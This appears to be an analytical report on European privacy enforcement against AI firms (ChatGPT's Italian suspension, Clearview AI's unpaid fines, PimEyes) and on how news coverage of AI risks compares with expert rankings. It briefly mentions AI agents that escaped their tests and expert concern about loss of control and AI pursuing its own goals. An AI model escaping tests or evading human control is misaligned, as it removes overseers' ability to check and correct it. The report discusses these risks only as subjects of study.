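The Garante could still win on appeal. Italy's Court of Cassation has overturned the same Rome court's annulment of a Garante fine of more than €26 million on the energy company Enel, according to GALA's *Enel vs Garante case*. Just after the ChatGPT ruling, the Garante couldn't yet assess whether to appeal because the court hadn't published its reasoning, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). By early December 2026, there were no public reports that it had appealed or had decided against it.

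### Europe follows, then stops

After Italy's order, privacy authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened their own investigations into ChatGPT. In April 2023, the European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce to coordinate them. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce offered only "preliminary views" and noted that investigations were continuing. The Cross-Border Data Forum article describes a call shortly after the Italian fine in which an official from another country's authority said that its decision on OpenAI was ready and should appear imminently, but the decision never appeared. By March 2026, only the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period (November 2022 to March 2023).

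Some authorities probably opened investigations because Italy had, but the French and Polish authorities had complaints they would have had to deal with anyway. The French authority had received at least five, and the Polish one acted on a complaint from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, about whom ChatGPT had invented biographical details. Publicity about Italy may have prompted some of these complaints. Every national authority was also free to act because OpenAI had no EU establishment. If OpenAI had set up in Ireland before launching ChatGPT, most of these authorities would have had to let the Irish authority lead, however much coverage there was.

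The end of the burst also has a legal explanation. Once Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary, other authorities had good reason to hand over their files, and several did. Fading public interest might also have slowed them. The two explanations are hard to separate because an authority that had lost either interest or jurisdiction would have published nothing.

### How far attention explains the order

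News coverage can influence an authority by informing it or by making inaction embarrassing. In the Italian case, there is direct evidence that coverage informed the Garante. The GDPR requires companies to notify authorities of many data leaks, and the Garante held that OpenAI had failed to do so, which OpenAI disputed. The Garante received 2,415 such notifications in 2025, according to the press summary of its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). If OpenAI had sent one in March 2023, officials would have learned of the leak through ordinary channels. The press made up for the company's failure, and the Garante acted as a competent regulator should when it responded to the reports.

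The evidence that news coverage put pressure on the Garante is weaker. The authority acted quickly, and against the best-known AI product in the world, but urgent powers exist for that purpose. The Garante's president could use them without waiting for a full board decision, which made the suspension more like an ambassador's disaster declaration than a fine. Coverage may therefore have influenced it more than it would have influenced a full investigation.

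We also can't tell from the choice of ChatGPT whether the Garante was responding to press coverage or to the number of people at risk. A product becomes famous partly because many people use it, and a privacy breach does more harm if it affects more people. An authority that ranked cases purely by the number of people at risk might well have put ChatGPT near the top of its list in March 2023.

Replika, a "virtual companion" chatbot, provides a better test because it was far less famous. In early February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, the Garante ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The law firm Lewis Silkin overlooked this precedent when it called the suspension of ChatGPT "an unprecedented move" in *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes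 again* (2025). The Garante didn't drop the Replika case when ChatGPT came to dominate the news, and it fined Luka €5 million in 2025. However, its announcement of the Replika order mentioned press reports. The case is therefore good evidence that the Garante was willing to suspend a chatbot that wasn't world-famous, but not that it found its cases without the press.

Later cases better fit the theory that public attention drives enforcement. On 30 January 2025, the Garante ordered the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Its press summary introduces DeepSeek as a system that had "millions of downloads" within a few days. In October 2025, the Garante provisionally restricted Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people. Its summary of that case describes public alarm about such apps, intensified by numerous media reports,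 and mentions victims from entertainment and politics. But people had also been sending the Garante reports about deepfakes directly. Clothoff both drew public attention and caused serious harm, and it's hard to see what better target the Garante neglected by choosing it.

These cases make up a tiny part of the Garante's work. In 2025, it issued 506 corrective measures and penalties, carried out 130 inspections, and responded to 4,288 complaints and almost 146,000 less formal reports. Much of that work concerned unwanted sales calls, medical records and security cameras. The Garante's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) says that officials can't visit every site with a reported camera, so they prioritize based on how serious the reported facts are and the concrete risk to people's rights.

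The ChatGPT and DeepSeek cases alone give a badly distorted picture of how the Garante uses its urgent powers, because it also used them in cases with no famous AI product. In 2025, it imposed urgent measures on two IT companies after attackers obtained the data of about 7.6 million people from mobility and parking services. It also immediately banned Amazon's Italian logistics company from processing certain data on more than 1,800 warehouse workers, including notes on their health and union activity.

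The evidence supports the selection claim on timing. Press reports prompted the investigation, and without them the Garante would probably have acted later, perhaps after a complaint. The evidence is much weaker that the Garante acted against ChatGPT because the product was famous, since it had just taken much the same action against Replika.

### What the suspension achieved and what it cost

Within 17 days of the Garante setting its conditions, OpenAI had added a notice about training, ways to object and a basic age check to ChatGPT, and had opened its objection and deletion forms to users across Europe. These changes match the conditions so closely that the suspension order very likely caused them, or at least sped them up.

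The Cross-Border Data Forum article also argues that pressure from European investigations contributed to OpenAI's decision to establish itself in Europe, and that none of these changes would have happened voluntarily. The dates give some reason to doubt this. OpenAI told the court that it created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. It also told the Garante that it first drafted its assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks on 24 February, before the leak. OpenAI seems to have begun some of this work before the order, although the investigations may well have sped it up.

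The Irish authority has also obtained changes without fines. In June 2024, it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024, the authority went to court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. These results make the lack of surviving fines look like less of a failure. But a settlement with one company doesn't establish what the law requires of others. A company considering a careless launch also knows that OpenAI owes nothing under the annulled decision because it had set up in Ireland.

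DeepSeek could now try the same thing. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel because it has no EU establishment. Christakis and Monga point out that if DeepSeek set one up and had it recognised a month before the first fine, that fine and every pending one would be annulled under the Rome court's reasoning.

The suspension also disrupted work for people who used ChatGPT in their jobs. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared changes in Italy with those in other European countries over the same days, so that they wouldn't mistake a general slowdown for an effect of the ban. Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days, equivalent to about one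 day's output per developer, and then recovered.

Output recovered while the ban was still in force, apparently in part because people got around it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions, based on Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. This made the ban less disruptive for Italian users, but the order also protected their data less than it seemed to, because people who bypassed it were still giving OpenAI whatever they typed.

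The 50% figure covers only one kind of work, code on GitHub, over just two days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study of the same ban, notes that developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. The measured loss therefore came from losing one AI tool, and a ban on all of them might have reduced productivity far more. As the title suggests, the effect also varied between developers. Both studies deal with productivity, so they can't show whether the gains in privacy justified the disruption.

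### The risks the order could address

The order dealt with privacy, false information about people, and children's exposure to unsuitable answers, but not with what dangerous people could do with the models or whether people could keep control of them. At the time, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and the paid version on the more capable GPT-4. The Garante's conditions did not distinguish between the two models, and privacy law gave it no reason to. The regulator enforces rules on personal data and had no mandate over the capabilities of AI models.

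The Garante's role in AI remains limited. In its annual report, it complains that Italy's AI law of September 2025 did not put it, or any equally independent body, in charge of supervising certain high-risk systems under the AI Act, including those for biometrics, policing, border control and the courts. That role would still not have covered general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which are the AI Office's responsibility.

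The ChatGPT case is therefore poor evidence for the neglect claim. The Garante could not have spent the same staff time on loss of control or capability proliferation, because it had no powers over either. If the case displaced other work, that work was probably on things like hospital records, workplace surveillance and unwanted sales calls.

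## Why was Clearview AI fined so often, and with what effect?

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, sells a search engine for faces, mainly to police. Its software copies photographs from public websites and converts each face into a set of numbers that describes its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The US appeals judge Hamilton (2026) observed in *In re: Clearview AI* that the results can reveal someone's identity, relationships, politics and religion. Since 2022, regulators in five European countries have fined the company a total of about €96 million and £7.6 million. Unlike OpenAI, which fought its Italian fine in court, Clearview has ignored all of its European fines except the British one.

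### From a newspaper report to five complaints

Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* reports that almost nobody had heard of Clearview until January 2020, when the *New York Times* published its investigation, "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It". Americans then filed class actions, while in Europe the first complaints came from individuals. In January 2021, the Hamburg data protection authority found the database illegal but ordered Clearview to delete only the complainant's biometric profile, according to EPIC's *Hamburg DPA Deems Clearview AI’s Biometric Photo database Illegal* (2021).

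On 27 May 2021, four campaign groups complained about Clearview to five authorities. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* reports that the group filed in Britain and France, the Hermes Centre in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece and noyb in Austria. The groups had used people's right under the GDPR to ask a company what data it holds on them, and Privacy International added its own technical and legal analysis, so the regulators received much of the case already prepared. The groups argued that Clearview was processing biometric data, which the GDPR protects especially strictly, without consent or any other legal basis.

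Fortune (2021) reported that the groups hoped for a unified response. But Clearview had no EU headquarters and therefore no lead authority, so each regulator had to reach its own decision.

### The fines

All five authorities found that Clearview had broken the law, and four fined it. The Austrian authority instead told it to delete the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). The Dutch authority, which was not one of the five, later imposed the largest fine.

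| Authority | Date | Amount | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| UK | 23 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | A tribunal annulled it in October 2023. A higher tribunal partly allowed the regulator's appeal in October 2025, and Clearview appealed in turn |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| France | 20 October 2022 | €20 million, for ignoring an order of December 2021 | Unpaid |
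| France | 10 May 2023 | €5.2 million, for continuing to ignore it | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid |

Clearview had paid nothing toward the fines by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia. Vlačihová's June 2026 article still describes Europe as failing to enforce the fines. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of any payment.

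The British dispute is about jurisdiction. UK privacy law covers a company with no base in the country if its data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people there. The first tribunal decided that the regulator had no power over Clearview, but did not consider whether Clearview's service was legal. The higher tribunal held that UK law does apply to the company. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19–21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The court must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign governments exempts it. No judgment had appeared by early December.

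Clearview told the court that an order to delete data could end its business, Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. That is a lawyer's argument and may be exaggerated, but it suggests that the company fears an enforceable deletion order far more than a fine.

### Why nobody has collected the money

Clearview appears to have no offices in the EU and no assets there for an authority to seize. No treaty obliges the United States to collect the fines. According to a 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which Solomon cites, many countries, including the US, do not treat foreign administrative penalties as binding.

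Regulators have struggled even to deliver their decisions to Clearview. The Greek authority sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York. In September 2024, more than two years after the fine, the consulate recorded that nobody had come to receive it. Italy had similar trouble, and its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. In 2025, Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante, said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview formally. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that he suggested an American judge might then order the company to cooperate.

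A treaty might not have produced much money. The mediator in the American class actions, who had seen Clearview's accounts, said the company could not pay a judgment of even tens of millions of dollars. Collecting all of the European fines would therefore probably have bankrupted it.

The privacy group noyb has tried to hold Clearview's managers criminally liable instead. On 28 October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint in Austria, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Austria treats some privacy violations as crimes, and noyb argues that executives could face jail, particularly if they travel to Europe. The complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act, but it doesn't depend on Clearview having European assets.

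American courts have more power over Clearview, and the company has taken more notice of them. In May 2022 it settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except as Illinois's biometric privacy law allows, and requires it to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview has since extended the opt-out to other states or stopped doing business in them when new biometric laws required it.

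The class actions have been less successful. Because Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment, the parties agreed to give victims the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million. On 13 July 2026, Hamilton's court cancelled approval of that deal. The deal gave ten shares to each Illinois resident, five to each resident of California, New York and Virginia, and one to everyone else. Nobody had separately represented that last group.

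### What caused so many fines

Press exposure probably made the European cases possible, mainly by informing the people who later complained about Clearview's database. The coordinated complaints came 16 months after the *New York Times* article, and the first fine came more than two years after it, so the timing doesn't suggest that officials were rushing to respond to headlines.

The complaints better explain which authorities acted. All five authorities that received a complaint in May 2021 ruled against Clearview within two years. Authorities must deal with every complaint, so they could not simply have dropped these once news coverage faded. This is fire-alarm oversight, with campaigners raising the alarm. But the campaigners may have chosen Clearview partly because it was notorious, in which case media attention influenced the authorities indirectly.

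The breach was also unusually easy to establish. The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people, with narrow exceptions, and Vlačihová concludes that Clearview meets none of them. Clearview had also failed to appoint an EU representative, a further breach that regulators could establish without a technical investigation. The company barely defended itself. It skipped its hearing in France and never responded to the Greek authority, so regulators could win without the long argument they would have faced from a company like OpenAI.

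It's harder to tell how much the authorities copied one another. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, but the Italian and Greek authorities appear to have imposed what they saw as the maximum, so they could have arrived at that figure separately. Still, earlier decisions probably made later ones easier to write and defend.

Clearview was fined repeatedly in large part because it had no lead authority. With one, the four EU complaints might have led to a single fine. Each authority acted for its own residents; the Greek order, for example, covered people in Greece. The number of fines is therefore much higher than the number of times regulators independently decided that Clearview was a priority.

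### A less famous face-search company

Like Clearview, PimEyes collects faces from the internet and lets users search them. Clearview's customers are now American government agencies and their contractors, but PimEyes sells to anyone. In Germany, a subscription costs €32.90 a month and allows up to 75 searches a day (Köver, 2026, *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*). PimEyes therefore arguably poses the more direct danger to ordinary Europeans, especially because stalkers can use it. It was less famous than Clearview, but the German news site netzpolitik.org exposed it in 2020 and the *New York Times* covered it in 2022.

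Someone complained about PimEyes to the Hamburg authority in July 2020, ten months before the coordinated complaints about Clearview. In August 2022, the authority told noyb, which had joined the case, that it could not enforce a decision. The authority closed the case in November 2025, according to kantorkel's *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (2026). It considered PimEyes's conduct illegal but sent the company only an "information letter", according to *No action taken against PimEyes*, in which noyb announced a lawsuit against the authority in April 2026.

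The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also treated Clearview and PimEyes very differently. The privacy group Big Brother Watch complained about PimEyes in November 2022. The ICO closed that case on 23 March 2023, ten months after fining Clearview, with "no further action" and no formal investigation, according to its response to a freedom of information request. It mentioned that another authority was investigating PimEyes, which may have influenced its decision.

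Press coverage prompted one case against PimEyes, but evidently wasn't enough to bring a penalty. The authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings on 26 May 2021, the day before the coordinated complaints about Clearview. Numerous media reports had drawn its attention to PimEyes, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Gesichtserkennung* (2021). It sent the company a long list of questions with a four-week deadline, but more than five years later, no fine has become public.

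The contrast between Clearview and PimEyes fits the theory that regulators punish famous companies and neglect obscure ones. The strength of the law doesn't explain it, because the GDPR is easier to apply to PimEyes, which sells directly to people in Europe, than to a company whose only customers are foreign governments. The difficulty of collecting a fine doesn't explain it either, because Greece fined Clearview despite the same difficulty that kept Hamburg from acting against PimEyes.

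However, the two companies differ in more than fame. Clearview faced a coordinated campaign in five countries, while the complaints about PimEyes were scattered. Clearview also had a known address in New York, whereas PimEyes has variously claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles, Belize and Dubai, so an official might reasonably have expected a case against it to achieve even less. With only two companies to compare, we can't separate the effect of publicity from those of organised complaints and a fixed address.

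A newer law has not yet solved the problem. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. Germany did not name an authority to enforce this ban until summer 2026. Köver reports that by October, the authority had received one complaint about PimEyes. It could investigate on its own initiative but declined to say whether it was doing so.

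### What the later fines added

After Clearview ignored a fine of €20 million, there was little reason to expect it to pay another. The clearest example is the French penalty of May 2023. The French authority had ordered Clearview to delete data, fined it for ignoring the order, and then fined it again for still ignoring it. These steps would have put pressure on a company that expected to pay, but they probably put little on Clearview.

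Greek officials considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight, though they didn't expect to collect it. One told Solomon that it was "the strategy of name and shame". But Clearview was already well known, and its remaining customers were American agencies with little reason to care what a Greek regulator thought.

The British and Dutch cases added more. Because Clearview appealed in the UK, the regulator obtained a ruling that "behavioural monitoring" includes automated processing, which could help against other foreign companies if it survives the current appeal. But the case took a lot of work. The core documents for the first tribunal alone came to 1,700 pages, according to Biometric Update. The Dutch authority targeted people it might be able to punish. It warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview could bring them large penalties, and began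 investigating whether the company's directors were personally liable.

The repeated fines may have discouraged Clearview from entering the EU market, but they can't have driven it out. In May 2021, nine months before the first fine, the company already said that it was not available to EU customers and had never had a contract with one, according to IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*. Public criticism and the American settlement did more than the fines to make it retreat from private customers.

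The fines have not stopped Clearview from collecting Europeans' faces. The company claimed to have more than 3 billion images in 2021 and more than 60 billion by October 2025. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it could not delete French residents' data because a photograph doesn't show who is French. Clearview has also kept expanding in the United States. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking accounts for missing-person investigations. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates.

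Warning customers is a better justification for the fines, because a regulator can fine a Dutch police force or shop even if it can't enforce a fine against Clearview in New York. There is less evidence that the fines deterred imitators. PimEyes, a Clearview rival, stayed online throughout, and IrpiMedia found other cheap face-search services, often anonymous, that take cryptocurrency and operate offshore. In May 2024, campaigners wrote to the UK regulator after an investigation revealed that even London's Metropolitan Police had used PimEyes, according to Privacy International's *Joint letters to the Information Commissioner and Commissioner of the Metropolitan Police*.

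Authorities had other options against PimEyes. noyb suggests freezing its funds in Europe, ordering its service providers to delete data, or acting against its Georgian managing director. Any of these might fail, and PimEyes could move again. But PimEyes takes subscriptions from people in Europe, so authorities may be able to seize or block some of its money, which they can't do with Clearview's. A serious attempt to cut off that money would probably have protected Europeans from face search more than another unpaid fine on Clearview.

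## Which AI risks does the news cover, and which do experts rank highest?

The famous cases of ChatGPT and Clearview AI can't show which AI risks the news usually covers. The claim that following the news leads regulators to neglect the gravest risks holds only if journalists give those risks too little coverage. Checking this requires counting news stories about each risk and measuring harm independently of coverage.

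Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979) made this comparison for ordinary dangers in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*. They counted the deaths reported in two local American newspapers and compared them with official statistics. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, yet the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Homicide's share of the coverage was also far larger than its share of deaths. People tend to make similar errors when they estimate how often each cause kills, but Combs and Slovic couldn't tell whether the coverage had caused these errors or only matched them.

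AI has no equivalent of death statistics, because many of the harms that worry experts most have not happened. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency faced a milder version of this problem in their 1987 report, *Unfinished Business*. They had poor data on many environmental problems and relied heavily on their own judgement. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, ecological damage and harm to things like property, then compared the rankings with opinion polls and with how much effort the agency put into each problem.

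EPA staff ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes from the ground, as a high risk, but the agency put little effort into it and the public worried little about it. The public ranked hazardous waste sites near the top and the EPA worked hard on them, although its staff considered the risk medium or low. Radon occurs naturally, so neighbours have no company to blame for it, as they can for a waste dump.

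### What the news covers

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives a detailed count of the negative impacts of AI reported in the news. It covers English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Of the 31,252 articles the researchers could download, 12,385 reported at least one negative impact. A language model, GPT-4o, summarised 36,793 such impacts and sorted them into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of earlier lists of AI risks.

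Across the six countries, 36% of the 12,385 articles mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm, such as job losses, and 33% mentioned misuse, such as scams, disinformation and cyberattacks. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20%, while system safety failures and misinformation each appeared in 19%. Privacy and security appeared in 15%, and human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance on AI, came last at 9%. These shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several harms.

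Socioeconomic harm led only because American outlets supplied 64% of the articles. In the other five countries combined, misuse came first at 37%, ahead of socioeconomic harm at 34%. System safety appeared in 20% of American articles and 14% of Australian ones. Privacy coverage varied less, from 14% in the United States to 19% in Israel, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

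GPT-4o's sorting seems fairly reliable. It scored 0.90 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy when tested on 300 impacts that the researchers had sorted by hand. The selection of articles is a bigger worry, because paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from downloading more than four-fifths of the articles they had identified.

The categories are also too broad to show how much coverage the hidden risks get. "System safety" includes both AI that escapes human control and unreliable chatbots, while "misuse" includes both biological weapons and fake celebrity videos. Allaham and colleagues found that 36% of articles in left-leaning American outlets mentioned some kind of misuse, but very few were about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

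A single category can contain opposite complaints. Right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36% of their articles, and left-leaning outlets did so in 25%. The right-leaning outlets often complained of bias against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color. An official who saw only these totals could misunderstand what the public was hearing.

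*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by the same three researchers, used narrower categories to classify 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Existential risk, which included human extinction, loss of control and AI acting against human interests, appeared in 7.2% of them, much less often than more familiar harms such as economic risks (25.3%), privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%). These figures are rougher, since GPT-4o scored only 0.60 at sorting articles into this study's categories. The two studies also used the same news archive and period, so they don't independently confirm each other.

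Both datasets end in October 2024, before AI agents that escaped their tests became news in 2026. The share for system safety may well have risen sharply since then, so the figures are best treated as a baseline.

### Why privacy leads enforcement but not coverage

European privacy authorities took the best-known actions against AI companies, even though privacy was one of the risk categories the news covered least. This suggests that authorities don't simply match their effort to the volume of coverage.

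Part of the explanation is how the researchers labelled the harms, because privacy law applies to many harms outside their "privacy" category. Italy's order against ChatGPT also concerned false information about people, which falls under misinformation in their scheme, and children's exposure to unsuitable answers, which falls under toxic content. The danger that the chatbot Replika posed to emotionally vulnerable users falls under human-computer interaction. Malicious surveillance and humiliating sexual images fall under misuse, so some coverage of Clearview and of apps that generate fake nudes probably counted there.

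The law also limits what authorities can do about the most heavily covered risks. Newspapers write a great deal about job losses, but a company generally breaks no law by replacing workers with software, so authorities seldom have a case to open.

Privacy's share of coverage over 34 months can also hide a sudden burst of articles about one company. If 50 of the articles in the six-country sample were about the ChatGPT leak and appeared within a few days, officials would almost certainly have noticed. But those articles would have raised privacy's share over the whole period only from 14.6% to 14.9%. The sample is also weak evidence of what Italian officials were reading, because none of its six countries is in the EU.

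These counts are evidence against the simplest version of the selection claim, that authorities divide their effort among risks according to how much coverage each gets. They don't contradict the narrower version that the ChatGPT case supports, that a burst of stories about a company prompts an authority that already has power over it to act. Testing the narrower version properly would require daily counts of articles about many companies, including those that had bad publicity but were never investigated.

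If bursts of news coverage matter more for enforcement than total volume, a risk can get years of coverage without leading to a single case. Much of the coverage of existential risk up to 2024 was about what AI might do in future, which gave regulators nobody to investigate.

### Incident databases inherit the news's choices

Databases of AI incidents may not give a regulator firmer evidence than headlines do. Two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, depend heavily on news reports, according to both *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* and the six-country study. Allaham and colleagues found 2,724 articles attached to the 529 incidents they took from the AI Incident Database, about five per incident.

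An incident that no journalist hears about is unlikely to be recorded. A visible failure in a popular chatbot might produce several entries, while a serious near miss inside a laboratory produces none. A regulator that ranked risks by the number of recorded incidents would therefore repeat much of the bias it was trying to avoid.

The same bias could mislead anyone checking whether enforcement tracks risk. If authorities acted most often on the kinds of harm with the most recorded incidents, they might have chosen well, or they and the database's editors might just have followed the same news coverage.

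News-based records still have the great advantage that journalists don't work for the companies they investigate. Reporters helped expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the flaws in COMPAS, an American system for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Allaham and colleagues therefore recommend using news to supplement expert assessments, while allowing for differences in country and politics. This is sensible, but news coverage can't show how many incidents journalists missed.

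### What experts rank highest

The most useful recent survey of experts divides the same seven categories into 24 narrower risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Seventy-nine percent of the experts completed all three rounds.

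For each risk in their field, the experts estimated how likely it was to cause each of five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Assuming no new safeguards, these five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
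|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are so close that the order of these five means little. The dangerous capabilities category covers harm from abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from criminals, accidents or an AI system with goals of its own. It therefore includes much of what worries people about loss of control and capability proliferation. The experts rated AI pursuing its own goals separately and gave it roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe.

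Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Concentration of power followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality with 21.6% each. If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk, so they agreed to some extent but were far from a consensus.

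Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest salience as one explanation, since experts were choosing partly among risks outside their own field. If so, the list is not a fully independent check on the news, because the experts' choices may reflect news coverage. The severity ratings are probably a better check, because only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity.

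The expert ratings also have weaknesses. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20% completed the survey. Other participants volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The number of experts rating a risk ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Of the experts who gave their location, 79% were in Europe or North America.

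The experts' probabilities also seem high compared with those from forecasting tournaments, whose participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the gap comes from how catastrophe is defined, since one tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. The experts' ranking is probably more reliable than their percentages, though they disagreed especially sharply about dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals, where there is little past experience to draw on.

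A broader group of researchers shared some of these concerns. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. More than half thought that six possible developments deserved substantial or extreme concern, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worse inequality. Of these, false information and inequality were already common in the news.

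The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't rank risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which synthesizes the evidence without making specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Two of its findings, described in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, help explain why ranking is hard. Tests before release don't always predict how a system will behave in the real world, and developers often keep important information to themselves. Outside experts therefore have to judge some of the gravest risks on incomplete evidence.

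The EU's code of practice under the AI Act names four systemic risks that makers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. All four resemble risks near the top of the Delphi rankings. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The code covers only large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, so the omission of discrimination from the four doesn't mean EU officials thought it minor.

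Expert rankings of danger don't directly show where enforcement would prevent the most harm. The survey's second scenario is more relevant, because it assumed that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective steps to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and their estimate for competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell by nine percentage points, and the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals fell by eight.

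These falls suggest that action would achieve the most on several of the risks that regulators are accused of neglecting, though the larger risks had more room to fall. The survey also didn't ask which measures would work, so an expert might have been imagining better security at AI companies or an international treaty rather than fines from a regulator.

### The case for putting present harms first

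Many researchers think this emphasis on catastrophe is a mistake. For *From Hype to Reality*, a study for the Pulitzer Center, Fermiano and Goerg held long interviews in 2024 with 12 specialists in fields such as digital rights, AI governance and journalism. Some objected that prominent people in tech had drawn journalists' attention to existential risk and away from biased algorithms, lost privacy and the treatment of workers. One wanted more attention to "existing harms, more than existential harms", so that reporters would go out and meet the people affected.

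Some of the Delphi experts made a similar case. One argued that biased systems already influence court decisions, medical triage and organ allocation. Another described formulas that overestimate kidney function in some groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. That expert also asked what to compare this harm with, since the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get.

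Present harms are easier for an enforcement authority to address. Officials can identify victims, compare how a system treats different groups and apply existing discrimination law. They would find it much harder to show that an inquiry into loss of control prevented anything. If enforcement should go where it prevents the most harm, a moderate harm that officials know how to stop may deserve more of their time than a larger one they don't know how to stop.

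The main counterargument is that a catastrophe could harm far more people and be irreversible, so an authority that waits for victims may act too late. The disagreement is partly factual, about how likely a catastrophe is and whether regulators could prevent it. Some Delphi experts doubted that current AI systems could have goals of their own, while others thought existing safeguards were clearly inadequate. The rest is a moral disagreement, which no survey can settle, about how to weigh existing suffering against a chance of much greater harm.

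In the 27-country study, discrimination appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk did, which doesn't support the complaint that existential risk dominates the news. But article counts don't measure prominence, and a famous scientist's warning on a front page may have more influence than ten short reports on biased software.

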